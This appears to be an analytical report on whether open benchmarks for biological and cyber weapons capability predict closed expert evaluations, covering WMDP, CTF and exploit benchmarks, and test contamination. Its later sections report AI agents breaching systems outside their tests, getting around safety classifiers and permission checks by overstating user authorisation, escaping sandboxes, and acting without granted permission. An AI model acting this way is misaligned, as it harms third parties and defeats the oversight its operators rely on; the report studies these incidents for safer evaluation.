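GPT-4.5 scored 83% on WMDP's biology questions but no more than 59% on any stage of OpenAI's private ones. Such a gap would matter little if the models with the highest open scores also gave the most dangerous help in closed tests. A developer could then rely on the open test most of the time and call in experts only for models near a capability threshold. Otherwise, a developer reassured by a low open score could skip a closed test that would have found a dangerous capability.

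### A study that would settle it

Researchers would need to give both kinds of test to many models, say thirty from several companies. The models should range from weak to leading, with extra ones close to the threshold, where decisions are hardest. Researchers would run the same open benchmarks, with the same elicitation, on a version of each model without safeguards. Panels of experts would then question that version in private for a fixed number of hours, rate how dangerous its help was, and decide whether it had crossed the threshold.

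The experts should not know which model they are questioning or how it scored on the open tests. The ratings that companies have published are a poor substitute because company staff have usually seen a model's benchmark scores before they rate it. A match between scores and ratings could mean only that the staff trusted the scores.

Two separate panels should question every model, because experts disagree and unreliable results can't be predicted accurately. A test's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. The highest correlation researchers can expect between two tests is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the benchmark's reliability were 0.95 and the panels' were 0.6, that limit would be √(0.95 × 0.6), or about 0.75. Researchers who used only one panel might blame the benchmark for a low correlation caused by disagreement among experts.

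To compare the rankings, the researchers could use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With thirty models and a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 0.95, which is precise enough to be useful.

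Threshold decisions require much more data. Suppose the panels put ten of the thirty models over the threshold, and the benchmark flags all ten. A benchmark that misses a quarter of dangerous models would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%, the researchers would need to test it on 59 dangerous models without a miss, and there may not be that many sufficiently different models. They would also have to choose the benchmark's cutoff in advance, because a cutoff chosen to fit these thirty models would probably fit the next one less well. Gupta and colleagues likewise concluded from Amazon's trial that testers should set thresholds beforehand and keep early warning signs separate from confirmed findings.

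### WMDP and its withheld questions

No published study appears to have tested whether open benchmark scores predict the results of closed red-team evaluations. In the closest work, Li and colleagues compared two models' scores on WMDP's public biology questions with their scores on 122 questions withheld as too sensitive. Each model scored about the same on both sets, both before and after unlearning. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

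The comparison produced only four pairs of scores. In the paper's first version, unlearning cut Yi-34B's public score from 76.3% to 30.9% and Zephyr-7B's from 65.5% to 29.3%. The four results form two clusters, one fairly high and one close to the 25% expected from guessing. Almost any two biology tests would place a model in the same cluster. A developer more likely needs to distinguish two models about ten points apart, and only the two scores from before unlearning are relevant to that.

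The unlearning experiment adds some evidence that open scores predict closed ones, because Li and colleagues removed knowledge from a model and both scores fell. Their method used biology papers, not the test questions, so the fall on the withheld questions was not guaranteed. However, a method that also erases ordinary virology would probably lower scores on any virology test, even one that measured weapons knowledge poorly. The study also linked an open benchmark to a secret one, not to the judgement of experts who had questioned a model.

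### General ability as the common cause

Two tests can agree because both depend on a model's general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general ability. For each of 26 chat models, it combined the scores on twelve general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and everyday reasoning, into a single number. The rank correlation between this number and the WMDP score was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cyber. (The paper prints these figures as negative because it counts a high WMDP score as less safe.) For biology, the correlation with the computing power used in training was higher, at 0.911, so computing power alone could have predicted most of the biology ranking.

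Expert ratings probably follow general ability too, since a model that reasons better gives better advice on most subjects. Suppose that expert ratings have a correlation of 0.85 with general ability and 0.80 with WMDP biology. (These two figures are invented.) The partial correlation estimates how well WMDP would predict the experts' ratings among models of equal general ability:

(0.80 − 0.875 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.875²)(1 − 0.85²)) ≈ 0.22

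A correlation of 0.80 would then arise mostly because stronger models do better at everything, and a mathematics test might predict the experts' ratings about as well as WMDP does.

Why two tests agree can matter even to a developer who only wants a low-effort warning. The agreement could break down for models whose knowledge of biology is unusually weak or strong for their general ability, such as those that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text. A dual-use benchmark is most valuable for these models, so a validation study should include several of them.

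The models in this analysis are from 2024 or earlier, but more recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai says that trends in other fields seem to line up with those in biology. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard covering nine companies' models and more than a dozen measures. It includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as Epoch AI's index of general ability. Comparing the two indexes model by model would be an easy way to update the 2024 result.

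### Public and private scores for DeepSeek V4

The best recent comparison of public and private results for the same model comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By DeepSeek's figures, its V4 model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which included non-public benchmarks, V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 did worse on a semi-private set of reasoning puzzles, a held-out software engineering test and a cyber benchmark, none of which were in DeepSeek's report. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them because V4 did badly on them.

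Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 was still the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed. The published scores therefore predicted fairly well which group of models V4 belonged to, but they predicted its place among the leaders poorly.

Secrecy may explain only part of the six-month difference. Developers tend to report the tests on which their models do well, and the two sets of tests also covered different skills. Most of the tests had nothing to do with weapons, and no experts probed the model for dangerous help. An earlier evaluation came closer to the design a validation study needs. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, CAISI ran seven models through 19 public and private benchmarks. If expert panels had also questioned those models, researchers could have made a rough first comparison of open and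 closed results.

### How saturation hides the differences that matter

An open benchmark can rank models well overall and still misrank the best ones. In an invented example, eight models take an open benchmark, and experts rank them from 1 to 8 in a closed evaluation, with 8 for the model that gives the most dangerous help.

| Model (invented) | Open score (%) | Open rank | Closed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
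| A | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 86 | 6 | 8 |
| G | 87 | 7 | 7 |
| H | 88 | 8 | 6 |

Only F and H differ between the two rankings, each by two places, so Σd² is 8. The rank correlation is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. Among the top three models, it is −1, because the experts ranked them in the opposite order.

The open scores of the three leading models, 86, 87 and 88, are probably too close to rank them, which would explain why the closed test reversed their order. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so an exact reversal would happen by chance one time in six and does not show that a higher open score makes a leading model safer. The five weaker models produce most of the high correlation, but developers can tell without an expert panel that a model scoring 30% is less capable than one scoring 88%.

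Whether the benchmark is useful here depends on where the experts set the threshold for danger. If they consider F, G and H dangerous and the rest safe, a cutoff of 80% on the open test classifies all eight models correctly. If they consider only F dangerous, no cutoff does. A cutoff of 87% would wrongly flag G and H and clear F, and any cutoff low enough to flag F would also flag G and H.

Real WMDP scores already look like those at the top of this table. On the biology questions, Meta measured 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b, each with a margin of error of nearly two points. Code World Model, the lowest-scoring of the four models Meta tested, was 8.3 points behind the best model on these questions and 16.9 points behind on SecureBio's harder, text-only virology questions. Harder questions can therefore separate models that WMDP can't, although a wider spread doesn't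 prove that the resulting ranking matches an expert's.

Models can also surpass a benchmark's human baseline long before they reach 100%. SecureBio reported that one pre-release OpenAI model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every expert who had taken it. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored higher still. The test can still show which of two models scores higher, but comparing them with virologists no longer helps interpret the difference.

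Closed tests may have the same problem. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* calls measuring models that exceed all human experts a pressing and neglected challenge. A panel that knows less than the model may not be able to tell good advice from excellent advice, so its ranking of the best models could be as unreliable as the benchmark's.

One response is to set tasks whose results are easier to check than to produce. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends that a program rather than a person grade what the agent makes, and that test makers specify human baselines precisely. According to Cai, researchers have also tried, in a real laboratory, some of the protocols that models wrote for the benchmark, which makes the results more relevant to practical work.

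### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave people the kinds of questions and computer tasks that developers normally give to models. Their results help show whether a model's own score predicts what its users achieve.

The study had 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months, switching between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did one long computer task, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

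Across the eight sets, novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds (correct answers per incorrect answer). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and might have done better with more than the 15 to 30 minutes they had per question.

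| Score (%) | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1 | 27.7 | – | 22.2 |
| Human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 41.1 (average) | 31.0 |
| Molecular biology | – | 25.3 | 49.2 | 32.5 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8 | 21.1 (best) | – |

On most sets, the best model alone outscored novices who had several models to help them. In molecular biology, the novices scored about half as much as the model. About 83% of the novices tried to check the models' answers, but novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may lose marks by overruling a more accurate model.

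The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, on which novices with models beat the best model working alone. That result is somewhat less certain because a few participants found the test's questions online. A model's score did not reliably predict its users' scores. Novices roughly matched the average model on human pathogens but scored far below it in molecular biology.

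On a long virology design task, access to models made no clear difference. Novices without models scored 58.2%, and those with them scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key research paper. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding the right source rather than understanding it better. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so their explanation is uncertain.

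Zhang and colleagues argue that safeguards barely hindered the novices, because 89.6% of those who had access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. But most benchmark questions leave out the most hazardous details, so the models had less reason to refuse. The finding is weaker evidence of how much safeguards would hinder novices who asked for those details.

The results also do not show that novices could do the laboratory work. Active Site's trial found no significant gain in such work with models from the same period. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that accuracy on written or computer tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory. It also describes SPIKE-Bench, a test in which a model's refusals poorly predicted how risky its protein designs were.

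Each extra step between a score and real harm weakens the prediction. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, describes how validity declines along chains of proxies. Suppose open scores correlate at 0.8 with expert ratings, expert ratings at 0.8 with the quality of users' plans, and plan quality at 0.8 with laboratory success. If each measure depends only on the one before it, the correlation between open scores and laboratory success is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Open scores would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in laboratory success.

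### Why reported misuse cannot yet validate either test

One way to check tests of dangerous capability would be to see whether the models that look most dangerous in them later give the most help to people attempting serious harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains some of the first public evidence of this kind from a company. It describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for biological work that could also support weapons development, three involving viruses and two involving venoms or toxins.

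None of the five cases has a known harmful outcome to compare with a test result. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. Much of the work had a plausible medical purpose. If Claude gave someone excellent advice on a treatment for pain, it would be a mistake to count the case as either a success or a failure for a weapons test.

The cases are also not a representative sample, because Anthropic chose notable ones from the activity it had detected. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Nobody knows how many dangerous projects it missed, or how many people tried to misuse Claude and gave up.

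Safeguards can make the most capable models look the least dangerous. In one case, a researcher planning work on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the company's filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the models gave limited help, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study design. Suppose a strong model could help with 50 of 100 harmful projects, but its safeguards stop 48 of those, while a weak model could help with 10 and has no safeguards. Investigators would find 2 projects that used the strong model and 10 that used the weak one. If they measured capability by these counts, they would wrongly conclude that the weak model was more capable.

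The uplift estimates are Anthropic's own judgements, and nobody could observe what the same researchers would have achieved without Claude. The researchers were also professionals, so the cases are weak evidence about tests of how much a model helps novices.

Anthropic considers evaluations ambiguous evidence of dangerous use. Its five cases do not resolve that ambiguity and are more useful for deciding what to test. In one case, Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical analysis plans. A multiple-choice benchmark measures little of that ability. Test makers could set a harmless version of this task, have experts grade the results without knowing which model wrote them, and check whether the models with the best benchmark scores also write the best research plans.

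## Testing for cyber capability

When a model is asked to break into a computer, testers can usually run its code to see whether the attack works, whereas a biologist reading a model's plan for an experiment has to estimate whether it would work. A program can therefore grade the cyberattack itself, so test makers don't have to rely on proxy questions. They can even publish the test if it uses flaws that the software's makers have already fixed.

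This makes the trade-off between open and closed tests milder in cyber than in biology. The trade-off remains because a program can confirm only that an attack worked on the test target. Experts still have to judge whether that target resembles anything worth attacking, and testers have the most reason to keep realistic targets secret.

### From quiz questions to real software

Cyber tests can be roughly ordered by how hard they are to run. The easiest are knowledge questions, such as those in WMDP's cyber section, which measure what a model knows about hacking but not whether it can hack.

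Developers also use capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, which they borrowed from competitions between human hackers. The organisers hide a short piece of secret text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the contestant has to retrieve it. A contestant who produces the flag has almost certainly broken into the system, so nobody needs to watch how they did it. But someone planned the solution to each puzzle in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that such puzzles test isolated skills and not the ability to run a whole attack on messy real systems.

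A third kind of test uses flaws from real programs. Testers give the model an old version of a program, usually with a description of the flaw. The model must trigger the flaw or write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow.

Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can link many steps into one attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes two that the UK AI Security Institute built, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The institute counts how many steps a model completes on each. OpenAI has 15 scenarios of its own. It acknowledges that they have no defenders to notice and respond to the attack, and that they contain less clutter than a real network, which makes the right path easier to find.

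In the hardest tests, the model searches for unknown flaws in software that people use. Testers have no answer key, but they can set a goal that a program can check. FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from the security company Irregular, uses this approach on current software and hardware.

| Kind of test | What outsiders can see | What testers keep secret | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Questions and answers | Questions too sensitive to release | A program |
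| CTF puzzles | Puzzles from past competitions | Some testers' own puzzles | A program checks the flag |
| Known flaws | The flaws and the scoring rules | Newer sets, such as OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench | A program, sometimes with an AI judge |
| Simulated networks | Short descriptions and pass rates | Usually the networks themselves | A program checks steps or goals |
| Unknown flaws in real software | Totals and general descriptions | The flaws and often the products' names | A program checks the goal, and experts check the target |

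Scores can be graded automatically and still not be comparable, because testers allow different numbers of attempts. Cybench, a public set of CTF puzzles, counts single attempts. For its own CTF puzzles, OpenAI reported the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts. A model that solves a puzzle on 20% of its attempts would score 20% by Cybench's method and 93% by OpenAI's (1 − 0.8¹²). The 93% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can practise in private, and the 20% figure to one whose failed attempts would alert the target.

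On OpenAI's simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of the 15 scenarios in March 2026, one fewer than the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex. Failing a scenario is good evidence that a model is unreliable at it, but not that the model is incapable of it, since a model with a 17% chance of success in each trial would still fail all 16 about 5% of the time.

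### Cybench, CyberGym and their successors

Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions, all fairly recent when its makers chose them in 2024. *Section 3*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on the 35 puzzles Anthropic could run, so Cybench is saturated. OpenAI's own capture-the-flag (CTF) set also came from public competitions. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that success rates on CTF puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its set as saturated.

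CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 flaws that researchers had found in real programs. The model reads a description of a flaw and must write an input that makes the program crash. A script then runs the same input on the corrected version of the program. If the corrected version also crashes, the model has triggered a different flaw and gets no credit. The check requires no human judgement, and anyone can repeat it.

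In Anthropic's April system card, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym and Claude Mythos Preview scored 83%. Anthropic later put Opus 4.6 at 74%, so the gap may have been closer to 9 points than 16. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated even though scores are below 100%. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and the instructions don't make it very clear that only the described flaw counts. Leading models can crash the programs more than 95% of the time when any flaw counts, so some of their failures are probably crashes caused by a flaw other than the one described.

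Developers have moved to harder benchmarks. Anthropic still listed CyberGym in its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, but used ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two tests based on real software in its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1. ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 kinds of progress on each of 41 flaws. ExploitGym has 869 flaws in the version OpenAI used and gives no partial credit. To pass, a model must take control of the target and retrieve a flag, and an AI judge must agree that it used the intended flaw.

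noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the model's release, lists several of the scores in the table below.

| Open benchmark | Contents | Reported score | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 CTF puzzles | Mythos Preview, 100% of the 35 tested | Saturated |
| CyberGym | 1,507 known flaws | Mythos Preview, 83% | Essentially saturated |
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws | GPT-6 Astra, 100% | Saturated |
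| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs to analyse | GPT-6 Astra, 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four | Nearly saturated |
| SEC-bench Pro | 183 flaws to find | GPT-6 Astra, 85.4% | Some room left |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws | GPT-6 Astra, 42.4% | Not saturated |

OpenAI first reported SRE-Bench results in the same card that showed Astra nearly completing the benchmark. ExploitGym has less room left for improvement than Astra's 42.4% score implies. Its makers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws in an earlier version could give an attacker full control in the standard setting. If 65% also holds for OpenAI's version, Astra solved about two-thirds of the solvable tasks (42.4 ÷ 65).

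Running code does not always show whether a model did what the test asked. SEC-bench Pro checks a model's discovery by running it against flawed and corrected versions of a program, but OpenAI found that this check did not reliably show whether the model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI added an AI agent to trace the cause of each crash and reported the change to the benchmark's maintainer. An outsider could make the same correction because the grader was public.

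Results from closed tests can be comparable across companies if one outside tester maintains and runs the tests. Irregular runs CyScenarioBench, a private set of long simulated attacks, for several developers, and it confirmed to Epoch AI that the results are comparable. Mythos Preview averaged 29.2% and its successor Mythos 5 averaged 36.7%, while GPT-6 Astra later reached 59%. The set had eleven scenarios in March and ten in September, so readers have to trust Irregular that it stayed equally hard.

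### Claude Mythos Preview: exploiting flaws and finding them

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber tests. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and treated the two abilities separately.

For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to outside organisations was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but there is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend.

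Epoch AI also explained why some careful people had seen no gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some test results came from an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Others came from benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The difference became clear on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Government tests found similar progress. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on CTF puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Claude Mythos then became the first model to complete all of the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, which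 implies nearly threefold growth in a year. By February it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted the flaws that 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview had reported. Reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

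However, Anthropic had also offered these organisations and others up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Suppose an older model finds one serious flaw for every $10,000 of computing. An organisation that raised its spending from $100,000 to $360,000 would find 36 flaws instead of ten, a 3.6-fold increase with no improvement in the model. Separating the effect of extra spending from that of a better model would require running the old and new models on the same code with the same budget and counting the confirmed flaws.

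Users' reports were mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that those tools were already very good. It may also mean that curl had few flaws left, in which case the result is weak evidence about ordinary software.

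Epoch AI thinks the model got better at finding flaws mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. A model that can exploit a suspected flaw can prove that the flaw is real, which saves human reviewers a lot of time. So the model's much greater ability to exploit flaws probably made it more useful for finding them, even if it did not find many that older models would have missed.

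Later results support scoring the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The company's access rules depend on a similar distinction, which a single cyber score would hide. Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, may search source code for flaws for any user, but its safeguards block riskier cyber work.

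### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

No lower-level test can show that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, which mainly concerns attacking many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI's earlier decisions had relied on such tests. In March 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High because the model reached the warning level on CTF puzzles, on simulated networks and on CVE-Bench, a public set of flaws in web applications. OpenAI said it could no longer rule out High capability but was not certain that GPT-5.4 had it. It considered strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

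The first decision on Astra was of the same kind. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. It published no scores, so outsiders could not check its reasoning. But OpenAI also committed to stricter security while it gathered more evidence, and a false alarm would have wasted only time and money.

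By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The public benchmarks contributed the least to this conclusion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested, but the score partly reflected memorization. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that.

OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench was a better test of unfamiliar problems, because its flaws became public after Astra's training data ended. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. Astra's drop from 100% does not measure how much it had memorised, because the newer flaws may be harder and the scoring may differ. ExploitBench's usual score combines progress from five attempts, while OpenAI describes the internal result as a rate of full success. The comparison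 between the two models is more reliable. Although the test was built on known flaws, Astra also found and used two previously unknown ones while taking it.

A second internal test, Sandbox Bench, used 22 targets resembling software in OpenAI's own systems. All but one of the flaws were unknown to the software's makers. Astra succeeded on ten targets and Sol on one.

The expert-led assessments matched the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not offer ideas or steer its research, because the threshold concerns what a model can do without human guidance.

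One target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, and it did so in another 12 hours. An automatic grader would have correctly recorded a working attack after 29 hours, but recognising that the target was too easy took someone who knew what a real browser should contain. The other target was the core of an operating system, and Astra gained full control of it from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

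Irregular's independent results were less dramatic. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for Sol.

| FrontierCyber challenges solved (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 63 |
| Medium | 15 | 30 |
| Hard | 17 | 39 |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

Irregular sorted the challenges by expected difficulty. Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The labels are therefore a poor guide to what is difficult for these models, and a failure at the Elite level may not mean what the name suggests. There were also only seven Elite challenges, so a model with a 35% chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

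Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, but the two tested different things. One of Irregular's browser challenges ran with the sandbox off, so even a success would not have been a complete break-in. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a great deal of time and many helper agents, and differences in resources could also matter. Irregular's negative result does not refute OpenAI's finding, because one confirmed success is enough to show that an ability exists, but it does suggest that the ability was not yet dependable.

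The threshold specifies "many" systems, so a strict reader could still object that a browser and an operating system are only two. OpenAI extrapolated from these two, with some support from the previously unknown flaws that Irregular found in phones, databases and other products. This took judgement that a benchmark could not have replaced, but it seems reasonable for a decision about safeguards, since waiting for more successful attacks would have meant working on a very dangerous model with weaker protections.

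The determination changed how OpenAI trained and released Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had already held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28 under new security requirements. At launch, the public could use Astra for defensive work such as reviewing code, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI blocked the model from creating exploits.

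### Undisclosed flaws and tests that cause harm

OpenAI and Irregular withheld details of the previously unknown flaws Astra found because many people were still running the affected software. The testers reported the flaws to the software's makers, who can check each report themselves. There is less need for secrecy once users have installed the fixes, so a company could promise a disclosure date. This would let outsiders audit at least part of a closed test.

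Realistic targets can stay sensitive even after their individual flaws are gone. Sandbox Bench resembles parts of OpenAI's own defences, so publishing it could still help someone attack the company. An attacker could likewise use a faithful copy of a power company's network to rehearse. Testers can share an invented network more freely, but it may be easier to attack than a real one.

Realistic tests also carry a hazard that written biology tests do not, because an agent instructed to break into a computer may break into the wrong one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym when they compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of this until a week later. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved, but Astra was not.

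OpenAI later used ExploitGym's hardest tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned work. Without its production safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Some ExploitGym tasks may have no legitimate solution, which gives an agent an incentive to seek a high score by other means. Removing impossible tasks would therefore make a benchmark safer as well as more accurate.

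Models sometimes work around restrictions outside cyber tests too. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

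A model can therefore overstep its limits without malicious intent, so testers should not rely on instructions alone to keep a test within bounds. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes simulated tests by independent evaluators in which Astra also overstepped its limits, attacking software maintainers and inventing identities. It sometimes asked for permission and carried on even though no human had given it. The fact that Astra stayed within bounds on OpenAI's ExploitGym test therefore does not show that it would do so elsewhere.

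Technical barriers are more dependable, though models that are good at breaking out of software will also challenge them. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside its test environment, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low rather than very low, partly because of recent incidents in cyber tests.

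OpenAI has since cut its riskier test environments off from the internet and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at Sol's level or above use tools. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The updated ExploitGym also keeps models offline. Removing internet access makes a test safer but can make it less realistic, since real attackers have it. OpenAI accepted some risk in its expert-led assessments by giving Astra web access under human supervision.

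The precautions also weaken one of the main arguments for open benchmarks. Anyone can still download ExploitGym, but running it safely on a model like Astra requires strong isolation and people who can stop the test at short notice, which a university group may not have.

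## Whether a result can be trusted: leaked questions and secret methods

Publishing a benchmark's questions exposes it to contamination, because a model that saw the answers in training may score well from memory. Closed tests leak less, but outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's account of them.

In dual-use testing, leaked questions tend to make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is, which usually leads to unnecessary caution. A secret method can hide a low-effort test and lead to false reassurance. Secret methods are therefore usually the greater threat to a claim that a model is safe, although leaks can also mislead a developer who compares its model with others.

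### How test questions reach a model

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common ways that benchmark questions leak into training data. Programs that collect web pages for training may copy a benchmark's files. Blogs and teaching materials repeat the questions. Question-and-answer sets used in later training may contain similar items. Some developers deliberately add test questions to the training data to climb the rankings. They have little reason to do this with a test of weapons knowledge, where a high score counts against the model, so leaks of dual-use questions are more likely to be accidental.

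A model with web search can also find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes among search results that only name the benchmark, pages that reveal part of a question's context, and pages that contain the answer. Testers can catch this by reading the search log, but they can seldom inspect the training data.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models for signs that test questions had leaked into their training data. Base models have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the question, any options and the official answer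 all matched the original, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced (%) | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
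|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjusted scores are too low to be estimates of ability, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. Exact reproduction of a question is strong evidence of a leak. But a model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it, so failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that there was no leak. None of the 20 benchmarks was a dual-use test, but WMDP has been public since 2024 and is exposed to the same accidental leaks.

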